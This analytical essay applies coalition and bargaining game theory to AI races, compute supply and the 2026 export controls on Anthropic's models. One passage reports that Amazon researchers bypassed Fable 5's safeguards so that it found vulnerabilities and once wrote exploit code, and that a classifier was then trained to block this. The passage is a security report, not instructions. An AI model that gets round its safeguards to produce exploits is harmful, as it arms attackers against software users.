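| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A mutual pause is possible if C is at least | Each state pauses whatever the other does if C is at least |
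|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. Below the lower threshold, both race. A smaller prize for the winner favors pausing, and so does greater uncertainty, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

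When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader's advantage gives it a 95 per cent chance of winning if both pause. The leader then pauses whatever the cost of catastrophe. The follower races unless that cost is at least 3.9 times the value of a safe win, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

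In this model, one state eventually wins the prize even when both pause, so the results apply better to an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and safely than to a lasting ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, and government action between 2023 and 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government rates the cost above the thresholds in the table.

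The model includes only two states, a limit Roussel and colleagues defend by arguing that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. They leave cases with more states to future work, but expect additional states to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Could a broker make cooperation safer?

Cooperation between developers can increase the risk of disaster. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), any two developers can share compute, data and technical discoveries, which raises the value of both. If they are worth 100 and 50 and cooperation adds 20 per cent to the total, each gains 15. But they also reach deployment sooner, which leaves less time for safety research, and everyone bears the greater risk.

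Kapelko proposes a broker that finds suitable partners and charges them a fee equal to the additional expected damage from their deal. The broker spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Developers would use the broker if the fee was lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Those that bypassed the broker would lose access to future deals.

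The proposal depends on the fee being affordable. In Kapelko's formulas, the fee and the gain both increase in proportion to how productive the deal is, so a more productive deal does not make the fee more affordable. The fee is affordable only if the possible damage is small enough relative to the combined value of the two companies. If a disaster threatened everyone, the right fee might exceed the gain from any deal. Preventing the deal could then be the best result, but the research fund would receive nothing.

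Kapelko also assumes that companies rarely cooperate directly because deals are costly to arrange, but SpaceX already rents computing capacity to Google and Anthropic, so this assumption may not hold for compute. The research can also speed up AI development if its results improve capabilities as well as safety. Kapelko shows that when too much of the research has this effect, arranging more deals does not help safety overtake capabilities.

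The model allows any number of developers, but they can make deals only in pairs. When two developers make a deal, a third bears its share of the added risk and can seek a deal of its own. It cannot join the other two in a coalition of three, so the model does not show whether such a coalition would last.

### Sharing data with competitors

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) allows for larger coalitions. It considers firms that use machine learning to reduce their costs. More data improves a firm's machine learning models, so sharing data lowers its costs but also helps its competitors. With two firms, sharing becomes more attractive when their products are less alike or when the learning task is harder, because extra data is then more useful.

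A firm also wants a partner with enough data to offer. In the theoretical model, a partner must hold about 41 per cent of the combined data when the products are interchangeable and the learning task is easy. If the products are half as similar on the model's scale, the requirement falls to a third. When firms can share part of their data, the smaller firm shares everything, while a much larger firm shares very little.

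Their equations for three firms can produce a complete set of values for A, B and C. Suppose the parties have 5, 4 and 3 units of data, their products are interchangeable, and each firm's cost per unit of output is 1 divided by the data available to it. Their profits, on a convenient scale, are:

| Who shares data | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 97 | 61 | 20 |
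| A and B | 123 | 123 | 5 |
| A and C | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| B and C | 47 | 84 | 84 |
| All three | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Firm C loses three-quarters of its profit when A and B share data, even though it keeps all its own data. A and B each do better together than under any other arrangement, so they have no reason to include C. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's bargaining model, the firm with the most data makes the first offers. A would invite B, B would accept, and C would be left alone.

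Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated this bargaining with three and four firms, repeating each setting 10,000 times with random amounts of data. As with two firms, the average coalition was smaller when products were more alike and when learning was easier. They also found that a version of the α-core can keep unlikely coalitions together. In one example, the largest of three very unequal firms shares data with the second, although it would earn more if all three stayed separate. It stays because the other two might join forces if it left, but the second firm would have no reason to do so, since it would earn more alone than with the third.

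The firms in the model have similar data and do not pay each other for it. If A, B and C could make payments, C would be much harder to exclude. A and C earn 200 together, so C could offer A 150, which is more than the 123 that A gets with B, and keep 50. B could make a better offer in reply. The earnings of the three possible pairs (247, 200 and 167) add up to 614, more than twice the 252 that all three firms earn together, so no division would be safe from a competing offer.

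## How much bargaining power comes from controlling chips, cloud or models?

The three firms in the data-sharing example all contributed the same input, but a cloud company and an AI laboratory contribute different ones. Training a model requires both the machines and the laboratory, so economists call these inputs complementary. Each side can truthfully claim that there would be no model without it, so an input's necessity does not determine how much its owner receives.

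### One owner and two laboratories

Suppose one company owns all the available compute and two equally good laboratories want to use it. The owner and either laboratory can earn $1 billion together. Adding the second laboratory doesn't increase that amount, and nobody earns anything without both compute and a laboratory.

This game has the same structure as the data centre vote with a quota of 8, where A had a veto and needed either B or C. The owner gets everything in the core because the laboratories undercut each other until both get 0. The Shapley values are again 2/3 for the owner and 1/6 for each laboratory.

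If a second owner has as much compute as the first, both laboratories can work at once and the four parties earn 2 in total. Either owner and either laboratory could earn 1 together, so each such pair must receive at least 1. Each owner must therefore receive the same amount, p, and each laboratory 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. With one owner, the core contained only the division that gave the laboratories nothing, but it now also includes divisions that give them any share of the earnings, up to the full 2.

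| Owners | Laboratories | Each owner in the core | Each laboratory in the core | Shapley value (owner, laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67, 0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.65, 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17, 0.67 |

Compute is equally necessary in every row, but the shares change because the number of substitutes changes. Adding a third laboratory removes what the other two gained from the second owner, because one of the three is always idle and willing to work for less. The table also assumes that a second project is worth as much as the first. If the market had room for only one project, two separate pairs could each earn the whole prize, and the core would be empty.

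Real laboratories are not perfect substitutes. If the owner could earn 1 with the better laboratory and only 0.7 with the other, the better one could get up to 0.3 in the core. Its share depends on its lead over the next best, and that lead may shrink within months. Equally good laboratories could also stop the undercutting by bargaining as a single party. The Owen value would then give each 1/4 instead of 1/6, though competition authorities might object.

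### What an alternative is worth

The core often leaves a wide range, and two parties still have to settle on one division. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing it. If the total is V and the parties' outside options are a and b, they choose the payments x and y that make (x − a)(y − b) as large as possible, where x + y = V. The solution is

x = a + (V − a − b)/2.

Each party first receives its outside option, and the two split the rest equally. Nash derived this rule from four requirements: the parties leave nothing unclaimed, parties in identical positions receive the same amount, the units in which each party measures its gains don't affect the outcome, and removing a division they would not have chosen doesn't affect it either.

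Suppose a government would gain 100 a year from using a company's closed model, and supplying it costs the company nothing extra. If neither has an alternative, the government pays 50. Now suppose the government could instead use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. This model is some months behind the frontier and worth 70 to the government. A deal with the company now adds only 30, so the government pays 15 and keeps 85. Having the open-weight model as an alternative saves the government 35 a year, even though it still uses the company's model.

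This result assumes that the government could use the alternative while the talks continued. In 1986 the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that when disagreement hurts the parties mainly through delay, they divide what a deal adds to what each receives during the dispute. If a party must end the talks to use an alternative, such as an exclusive contract with another supplier, that alternative only sets the minimum the party will accept.

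| Value of the alternative | Payment if the government can use it during talks | Payment if using it ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 50 |
| 70 | 15 | 30 |
| 90 | 5 | 10 |

Open-weight models help a customer bargain partly because the customer can run them at any time without anyone's consent, though it still needs machines to do so. If running the model cost 30 a year, its value in the example would fall from 70 to 40, and the government's payment to the company would double to 30.

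According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, estimated in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the frontier. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts. A six-month delay may matter little for routine programming, but a lot for a bank trying to find flaws in its software before an attacker with a newer model does.

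### What a supplier can take back

A supplier's power over an existing customer depends on what the customer would have left if the supplier withdrew:

| Good | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | Rarely, though it can refuse repairs and newer chips | The machines, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Cloud capacity | At once, unless the contract requires notice | Data and models stored elsewhere |
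| Online model access | At once, unless the contract requires notice | The answers the model has already given |
| Published weights | No, though it can stop publishing new versions | The model, as long as it has machines to run it |

Suppose the government in the example already uses the closed model when a dispute over the model's price begins. If the company can suspend online access, the government would be left with the alternative worth 70, so it will pay 15 to settle. If the government has its own copy of the weights, it continues to receive the full 100 and has no reason to pay. A supplier of chips or weights therefore has to obtain its price, or any political concession, before delivery, while a supplier of online access can bargain again whenever the customer depends on it.

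Lupa.cz's *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy* quotes Stanislav Fořt, a co-founder of the security company Aisle, which uses open models that can run in a closed European environment. He says that his company is not subject to export controls and that its system has no "kill switches". Fořt has a product to sell, and protection from a remote shutdown depends on who controls the machines, since the same weights on a rented server would go offline if the server were shut down.

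### Cloud companies and laboratories

OpenAI's history with Microsoft resembles the move from one compute owner to two. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then held a right of first refusal on new capacity until October 2025. But the October agreement committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so OpenAI gained more choice over its future growth than over the capacity it already used.

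Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon and Google and also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Having several suppliers improves a laboratory's bargaining position only if they have spare capacity. When every data centre is full, laboratories compete for the same capacity, as in the game with two owners and three laboratories.

Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, which gives them less reason to overcharge it. A supplier that owned a fifth of its customer would lose about 20 cents in the value of its stake for every extra dollar it charged. But Google can also use the same machines to train its own models, so Anthropic has to pay at least as much as Google would gain by doing that. A cloud company without a leading laboratory of its own needs outside customers more than Google does.

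Nvidia and TSMC have fewer substitutes than the cloud companies do. Google's chips give some buyers an alternative to Nvidia's, but both companies depend on TSMC to make their chips. Switching cloud companies does not help a laboratory escape a chip shortage if both providers are waiting for the same manufacturer. TSMC would have the strongest position in the supply chain if only the number of substitutes mattered.

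### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. In April 2026, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor and an option to buy it for $60 billion. The investor Tunguz saw the two as complementary because he thinks success with coding agents requires compute, models and distribution. Cursor had the distribution, with $2 billion in annualised revenue, while SpaceX had the compute and a model, Grok, that had lost its popularity. He also says OpenAI and Anthropic own their compute, although both rent most of it.

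Shah and Kalia (2026) report that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company, paying entirely in shares, and completed the purchase in August. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and was already training a model with Cursor. The purchase made Cursor, an OpenAI customer, part of a rival company.

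On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and supply no new models before then. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk's takeover. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms.

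Cursor appeared to have good alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5 per cent of its AI traffic (Hart, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*, 2026). Truell had reason to play down the loss, and a share of traffic does not show how many customers would leave without those models. The consultancy IDC noted in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that developers could still connect supported OpenAI models through their own accounts. Cursor would still lose the built-in service and its contractual right to future models.

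The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Under the agreement, Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and receive the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also has stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, which a competitor can use to train its own models even after losing access.

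OpenAI did not say why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase or hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI. Such a rental deal would in effect trade compute for model access, but it is unconfirmed that SpaceX had this in mind.

IDC argued in September that the withdrawal had made model access a means of competing and would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. But OpenAI would have had little reason to return with its newest models if its main aim had been to weaken a rival. The new protections fit better with OpenAI's stated concern about misuse, though they would also fit a plan to use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. Neither company has disclosed the price, so outsiders cannot tell which gave up more.

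### What the United States ordered in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a News Times (2026) report based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter.

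Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

| Date | Decision | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models | None |
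| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Fable 5 users worldwide, and approved Mythos 5 partners |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the day after they ended. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives a shorter period that fits only the organisations that Commerce cleared for Mythos 5 on 26 June. The State of AI cites a Reuters count of more than 100 companies and institutions in that group.

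Accounts also differ on why the government acted. News Times reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that his letter mentioned military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The letter seems to have named a risk without giving evidence for it, which matches Anthropic's complaint in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

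The concern began with Amazon, which both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same code, including some much weaker ones. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). There is no evidence that Amazon was seeking an advantage over Anthropic, but its report did far more damage to Anthropic's business than an ordinary dispute over cloud prices would have.

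### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report serious flaws in its safeguards quickly, and to provide staff and compute for joint research.

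It is unclear how far the models' return depended on these promises. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which notes Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement of 30 June, which refers instead to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

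Anthropic was in a weak position partly because the order took effect at once. It might have won in court, since the legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but a ruling months later would not have restored Anthropic's lost sales. The government also needed little internal agreement to act. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

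The government also had reasons to settle. American organisations had lost a tool for protecting critical infrastructure, and they were the first to get it back. In terms of the Nash rule, the shutdown reduced what both sides received during the dispute.

### Foreign customers had only one government to deal with

Foreign customers could buy from more than one American developer, but those developers were less independent of one another than they appeared. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. If two suppliers need permission from the same government, a customer in a dispute with that government gains little by switching between them.

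Suppose a foreign customer, a laboratory and the American government must all agree on access worth 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a second, equally good American laboratory enters, the laboratories' values fall to 1/12 each, while the customer's and the government's both rise to 5/12. The core still includes divisions that give the customer nothing, because the customer needs the government's consent whichever laboratory it chooses. If the customer had an alternative worth 0.7 that the American government could not block, it would get at least 0.7.

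Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published on 2 July, shows that access had only partly returned. It reports that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, even though the export controls had ended two days earlier. Both can be true of Mythos 5, because most European bodies had never had the model and the European Commission was still discussing access through Project Glasswing. In the meantime, the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, a week before the article, so cooperation on chips had not been enough to get access to the best models. Axios also notes that the Commerce Department can restrict access again.

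Foreign customers benefited in June because Anthropic could not separate them from American users. The order therefore disrupted Americans too, which made it harder for the government to maintain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider checking users' nationality. If developers adopt reliable checks, the government could cut off foreign customers without affecting Americans, and would have less reason to restore their access quickly.

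## What happens when shares and payoffs keep changing?

Developers add compute every quarter and release new models every few weeks, while contracts and treaties often last for years. An agreement that is stable when signed may therefore break down before it expires. The risk is greatest when shares are near a threshold, because a small purchase of chips can then change who is able to decide.

### Compute grows smoothly, but power jumps

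Suppose A, B and C decide by simple majority, so a coalition needs more than half of all the units of compute. B has 4 units, C has 3, and A keeps buying chips:

| A's units | A's share of compute | Who can win? | Shapley–Shubik index (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | Any two parties | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 7 | 50% | A with either B or C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 8 | 53% | A alone | 1, 0, 0 |

A's share rises by 7 percentage points and its index triples, while C keeps all its chips but loses all its influence. The change looks gradual only because A buys whole units. If A could buy fractions of a unit, its index would be 1/3 at any size between 1 and 7 units, 2/3 at exactly 7, and 1 above that. Growing from 2 units to 6 would give A no more influence, but two more units would then give it full control.

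The voting rule determines where the jumps occur. If a decision needs two-thirds of the units, A's index stays at 2/3 and C's at 1/6 while A grows from 5 units to almost 14. C's influence is small but steady, though A has a veto throughout. Basing votes on a three-year average of compute would help less, because it would only delay A's majority by a year. After years with 6, 7 and 8 units, A's average would still be 7.

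In 2011, Zick, Skopalik and Elkind studied how the index changes with the quota. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) examines the same question for weights drawn at random from several distributions. *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) reports that even a tiny change in the quota can make the values fluctuate sharply, and looks for formulas for their average.

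A party's Shapley–Shubik index at a single quota can differ from its share of the weight, but its average index over all possible quotas equals that share. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) links voting to bankruptcy, where creditors divide an estate too small to cover their claims. If each party's weight is treated as its claim, adding up its indices for every quota from 1 to E gives its Shapley value when the estate is worth E. Once the estate covers every claim, each creditor receives exactly what it is owed, so a party's indices over all quotas add up to its weight.

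The earlier example with weights of 5, 4 and 3 confirms this. C's index is 1/3 at a quota of 7, 1/6 at 8, 0 at 9 and 1/3 from 10 to 12. The average over these six quotas is 1/4, the same as C's share of the 12 units. If an important training run might need anywhere from 7 to 12 units and nobody knew which, C's share would be a fair estimate of its influence, but C would have no influence once engineers settled on 9.

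### How much change can a deal survive?

Payoffs can change in the same way. In the example where the pairs earn 90, 60 and 50 and all three parties earn 120, suppose A and B learn to use their machines together more efficiently, but the total for all three stays the same:

| What A and B can earn as a pair | C's maximum in the core | C's Shapley value | Is the Shapley division in the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
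| 90 | 30 | 28.3 | Yes |
| 92.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | Yes, but only just |
| 105 | 15 | 23.3 | No |
| 120 | 0 | 18.3 | No |

An increase of less than 3 per cent in what A and B can earn together is enough to bring the Shapley division to the edge of the core. For every 3 that the pair gains, C's fair share, measured by its Shapley value, falls by 1, while its bargaining position, measured by the most it can receive in the core, falls by 3.

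Parties that expect change can choose a division with more room for error. Under the division of 50, 45 and 25, A and B receive 95 together, so they would stay until they could earn more than that as a pair. A division of 56.7, 46.7 and 16.7 gives every pair 13.3 more than it can earn now, the largest margin that all three pairs can have at once. In this game, it is also the nucleolus, a standard solution that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next, and so on. C receives about 8 less than under the first division, but A and B would now stay until they could earn more than 103.3 as a pair.

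Sometimes the parties know only a range for each value. Suppose each pair might earn up to 10 more or 10 less than its figure in the table of gains, so A and B could earn from 80 to 100. A division that is safe throughout these ranges must give the pairs at least 100, 70 and 60. C can then receive at most 20 instead of 30, even though the middle of each range has not changed. With ranges of 15 either way, the pairs would need 245 in total, more than twice 120, so no division would be safe in every case. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) describes research on games with such imprecise values as rather limited.

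### Agreements made before the outcome is known

*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) reviews fifty years of work on games in which a coalition's value depends on chance. In the first model, by Charnes and Granot in 1976, the parties promise one another payments before they know what they will earn, then adjust the payments if the total turns out differently than expected. Granot proposed one simple rule for the adjustment, which keeps the payments in the same proportions.

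Proportional cuts can break up a coalition, even though they sound fair. Suppose A, B and C agree to split 120 into shares of 50, 45 and 25, but then earn only 108. If each takes a 10 per cent cut, C gets 22.5 and A and B together get 85.5. A and B will leave if they can still earn 90 as a pair. C now adds only 18 to what they can earn without it, down from 30, so C would have to accept a much larger cut than its partners to keep them in the coalition.

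About twenty years later, Suijs, Borm and colleagues separated two questions that Granot's rule combines. In their model, the parties first divide the expected total and then decide how to share any difference between the expected and actual results. For example, C could take a fixed 25 while A and B absorb all the gains and losses. When each party judges an uncertain payment by a chosen percentile, such as the median, a coalition's value depends on its least cautious member, because that member can take on the others' risk.

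Whether such a promise lasts depends on what the parties can do once they know the result. Suppose there is an even chance of a technical breakthrough that would help only A and B. It would change what they could earn as a pair, but not the other values:

| | No breakthrough | Breakthrough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A and B can earn as a pair | 70 | 110 | 90 |
| Fixed deal (A, B, C) | 50, 45, 25 | 50, 45, 25 | 50, 45, 25 |
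| Flexible deal (A, B, C) | 40, 40, 40 | 60, 50, 10 | 50, 45, 25 |

The fixed deal is stable on average, since A and B together get 95 and can expect to earn only 90 without C. After a breakthrough, however, they could earn 110 without C, so they would leave. The flexible deal gives each member the same average payment as the fixed deal, but no subgroup could gain by leaving, whether or not there is a breakthrough. C has good reason to accept an income that varies, because the most it could safely receive as a fixed payment is 10.

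Ieong and Shoham define the ex-ante core as the contracts that no group would reject before the uncertainty is over, and the ex-post core as the contracts that no group would reject in any possible state. If all parties care only about averages, both deals are in the ex-ante core but only the flexible one is in the ex-post core. Grabisch and Lorenzini find the second definition unnatural because only the true state matters after the event. But the requirement makes sense for parties drafting a contract, since they do not yet know which state will be true.

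The flexible deal also works if the parties disagree about the odds. If A and B put the chance of a breakthrough at 75 per cent, they would expect to earn 100 as a pair on their own, so they would refuse the fixed deal's 95. Under the flexible deal, they would expect 102.5 and stay. This matters in AI because there is no long record of similar breakthroughs for calculating the odds.

Other models focus on the parties' beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier developed the Bayesian core for parties that are unsure of one another's abilities. A deal is in this core if no party expects to do better in another deal that it believes its new partners would accept. Grabisch and Lorenzini's model allows each party to have different beliefs and distinguishes between even odds and complete ignorance. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* shows that a contract based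 on the Shapley value is in the ex-ante core if the game is convex before the uncertainty is resolved. As in games without uncertainty, the example does not meet that condition.

Habis and Herings start from the assumption that the parties cannot bind themselves in advance. Their weak sequential core, in a paper from 2011, contains the agreements that survive two tests:

- After the uncertainty is resolved, the division must be in the ordinary core, whatever the state.
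- Before it is resolved, no group may be able to leave with an agreement of its own that would be stable in every state and that all its members would prefer.

The second test leaves out groups that would later break up. The flexible deal passes both tests if the parties care only about averages, and the fixed deal fails the first. But under the flexible deal, C bears a risk that a binding contract could have removed. If C needed a steady 25 to run a hospital system or a power grid, no self-enforcing agreement could provide it.

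These models treat changes in value as outside the parties' control. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) considers games in which today's values depend on what happened earlier. This is closer to the AI case, since a partner that receives compute or model access this year may be a stronger rival next year and have less reason to keep its promises.

### How quickly do the real numbers change?

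The lead in model quality changes fastest. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

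This count overstates how often power moves between companies, because it includes models that replaced another model from the same developer. Epoch AI's table of leading reasoning models runs from o1-mini to o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes moved the lead to a different company. Some leads are also too small to be certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 142.7, but their 90 per cent ranges overlap.

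In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Astra set a record in mathematics but did not lead in software engineering, so a customer that mainly wants code might rank the two differently.

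The gap between closed and open-weight models has changed much less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had been four months behind since January, slightly further behind than in October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A government can therefore predict its outside option better than which company will have the best model. A contract for one named model would lose its advantage over free alternatives within months, so a lasting agreement has to cover that model's successors.

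Shares of compute change more slowly because data centres take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Much of the capacity that will open in the next two years must already have approval, so shares of compute are easier to forecast than the next leading model.

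Their report does not forecast those shares. It estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. The model adds up revenue and costs over twelve years, assuming that customers initially pay $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 chips and use 70 per cent of the capacity. It then adds a resale value and discounts future income at about 6 per cent a year. The resulting ranking changes easily:

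| Change | Effect on rank |
|---|---|
| US projects finish nine months sooner | United States rises from 2nd to 1st |
| US projects finish a year later | United States falls from 2nd to 5th |
| Indian projects finish a year sooner | India rises from 5th to 2nd |
| A long Gulf war delays Emirati projects by a year and raises costs | United Arab Emirates falls from 1st to 6th |

The values behind these ranks are close together. A one-year delay reduces the value of an American data centre by about 5.5 per cent, and the Emirates' advantage over the United States is only 3.5 per cent. If customers paid 5 per cent more, the value would rise by 8.5 per cent, more than either figure. Construction times outside the United States are also uncertain, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking is useful evidence of where companies might prefer to build next, but it would be a poor basis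 for weights in a coalition.

Two other projections do cover national shares. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses publicly disclosed plans for data centres to project that the American share of AI power capacity will rise from 67 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2030, when China would have about 5 per cent. An earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast gives the United States roughly 70 per cent by the end of the decade, China 15 per cent and Europe 3 to 5 per cent. Chinese plans may be less public, which could explain part of the difference between the two estimates for China.

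The projected totals differ far more. The disclosed plans add up to 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, while the AI Futures Project expected 435 in its 2025 forecast, which Europe 2031 draws on. But the American share is well above half in both projections, so if states voted by compute under simple majority, the United States would still decide alone in 2030.

### Which measure should count as weight?

Different measures can predict different coalitions even when they give the parties the same power index. In this invented example, a coalition needs 7 of 12 points, and the smallest winning coalition forms, as in Gamson's theory:

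| Weight based on | A | B | C | Smallest winning coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 | 4 | 3 | B and C |
| Revenue | 3 | 5 | 4 | A and C |
| Number of users | 4 | 3 | 5 | A and B |

Each party's index is 1/3 in every row, because any two can win. The party left out changes each time.

Scores for model quality are the hardest to defend as weights. Weights are added together, but two models with scores of 166 and 164 do not make a model with a score of 330. The scale also has no natural zero, so moving the zero can change which parties hold power even though the models stay the same. Suppose three parties had models with the top scores of September 2026, which were 166, 164 and 162. With those scores as weights, any two parties would have a majority. Subtracting 160 from each score would leave 6, 4 and 2, and the first party would have a veto. Subtracting 161 would leave 5, 3 and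 1, and the first party could decide alone.

Model quality fits better into the value of a coalition, v(S). If customers pay for the best model a coalition offers, a developer with the leading model contributes only its advantage over the next best. By that measure, the lead in September was worth about seven weeks of progress, and a rival's next release could eliminate the leader's bargaining position.

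Compute is easier to add up, since partners can often pool machines or divide work between them. But the analyst has to decide whose machines to count. Epoch AI suggests, as a first guess, that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each use about half of their parent company's compute. In an emergency, the parents could move more of it to their laboratories. As an illustration, the next table returns to the imaginary body of five developers that vote by simple majority, and compares the earlier indices with those that result from doubling the figures for Google and Meta:

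| Developer | Compute the laboratory uses | Google's and Meta's figures doubled | Same, but Anthropic has 1% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30% | 17% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 13% | 17% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| SpaceXAI | 13% | 0% | 7% |

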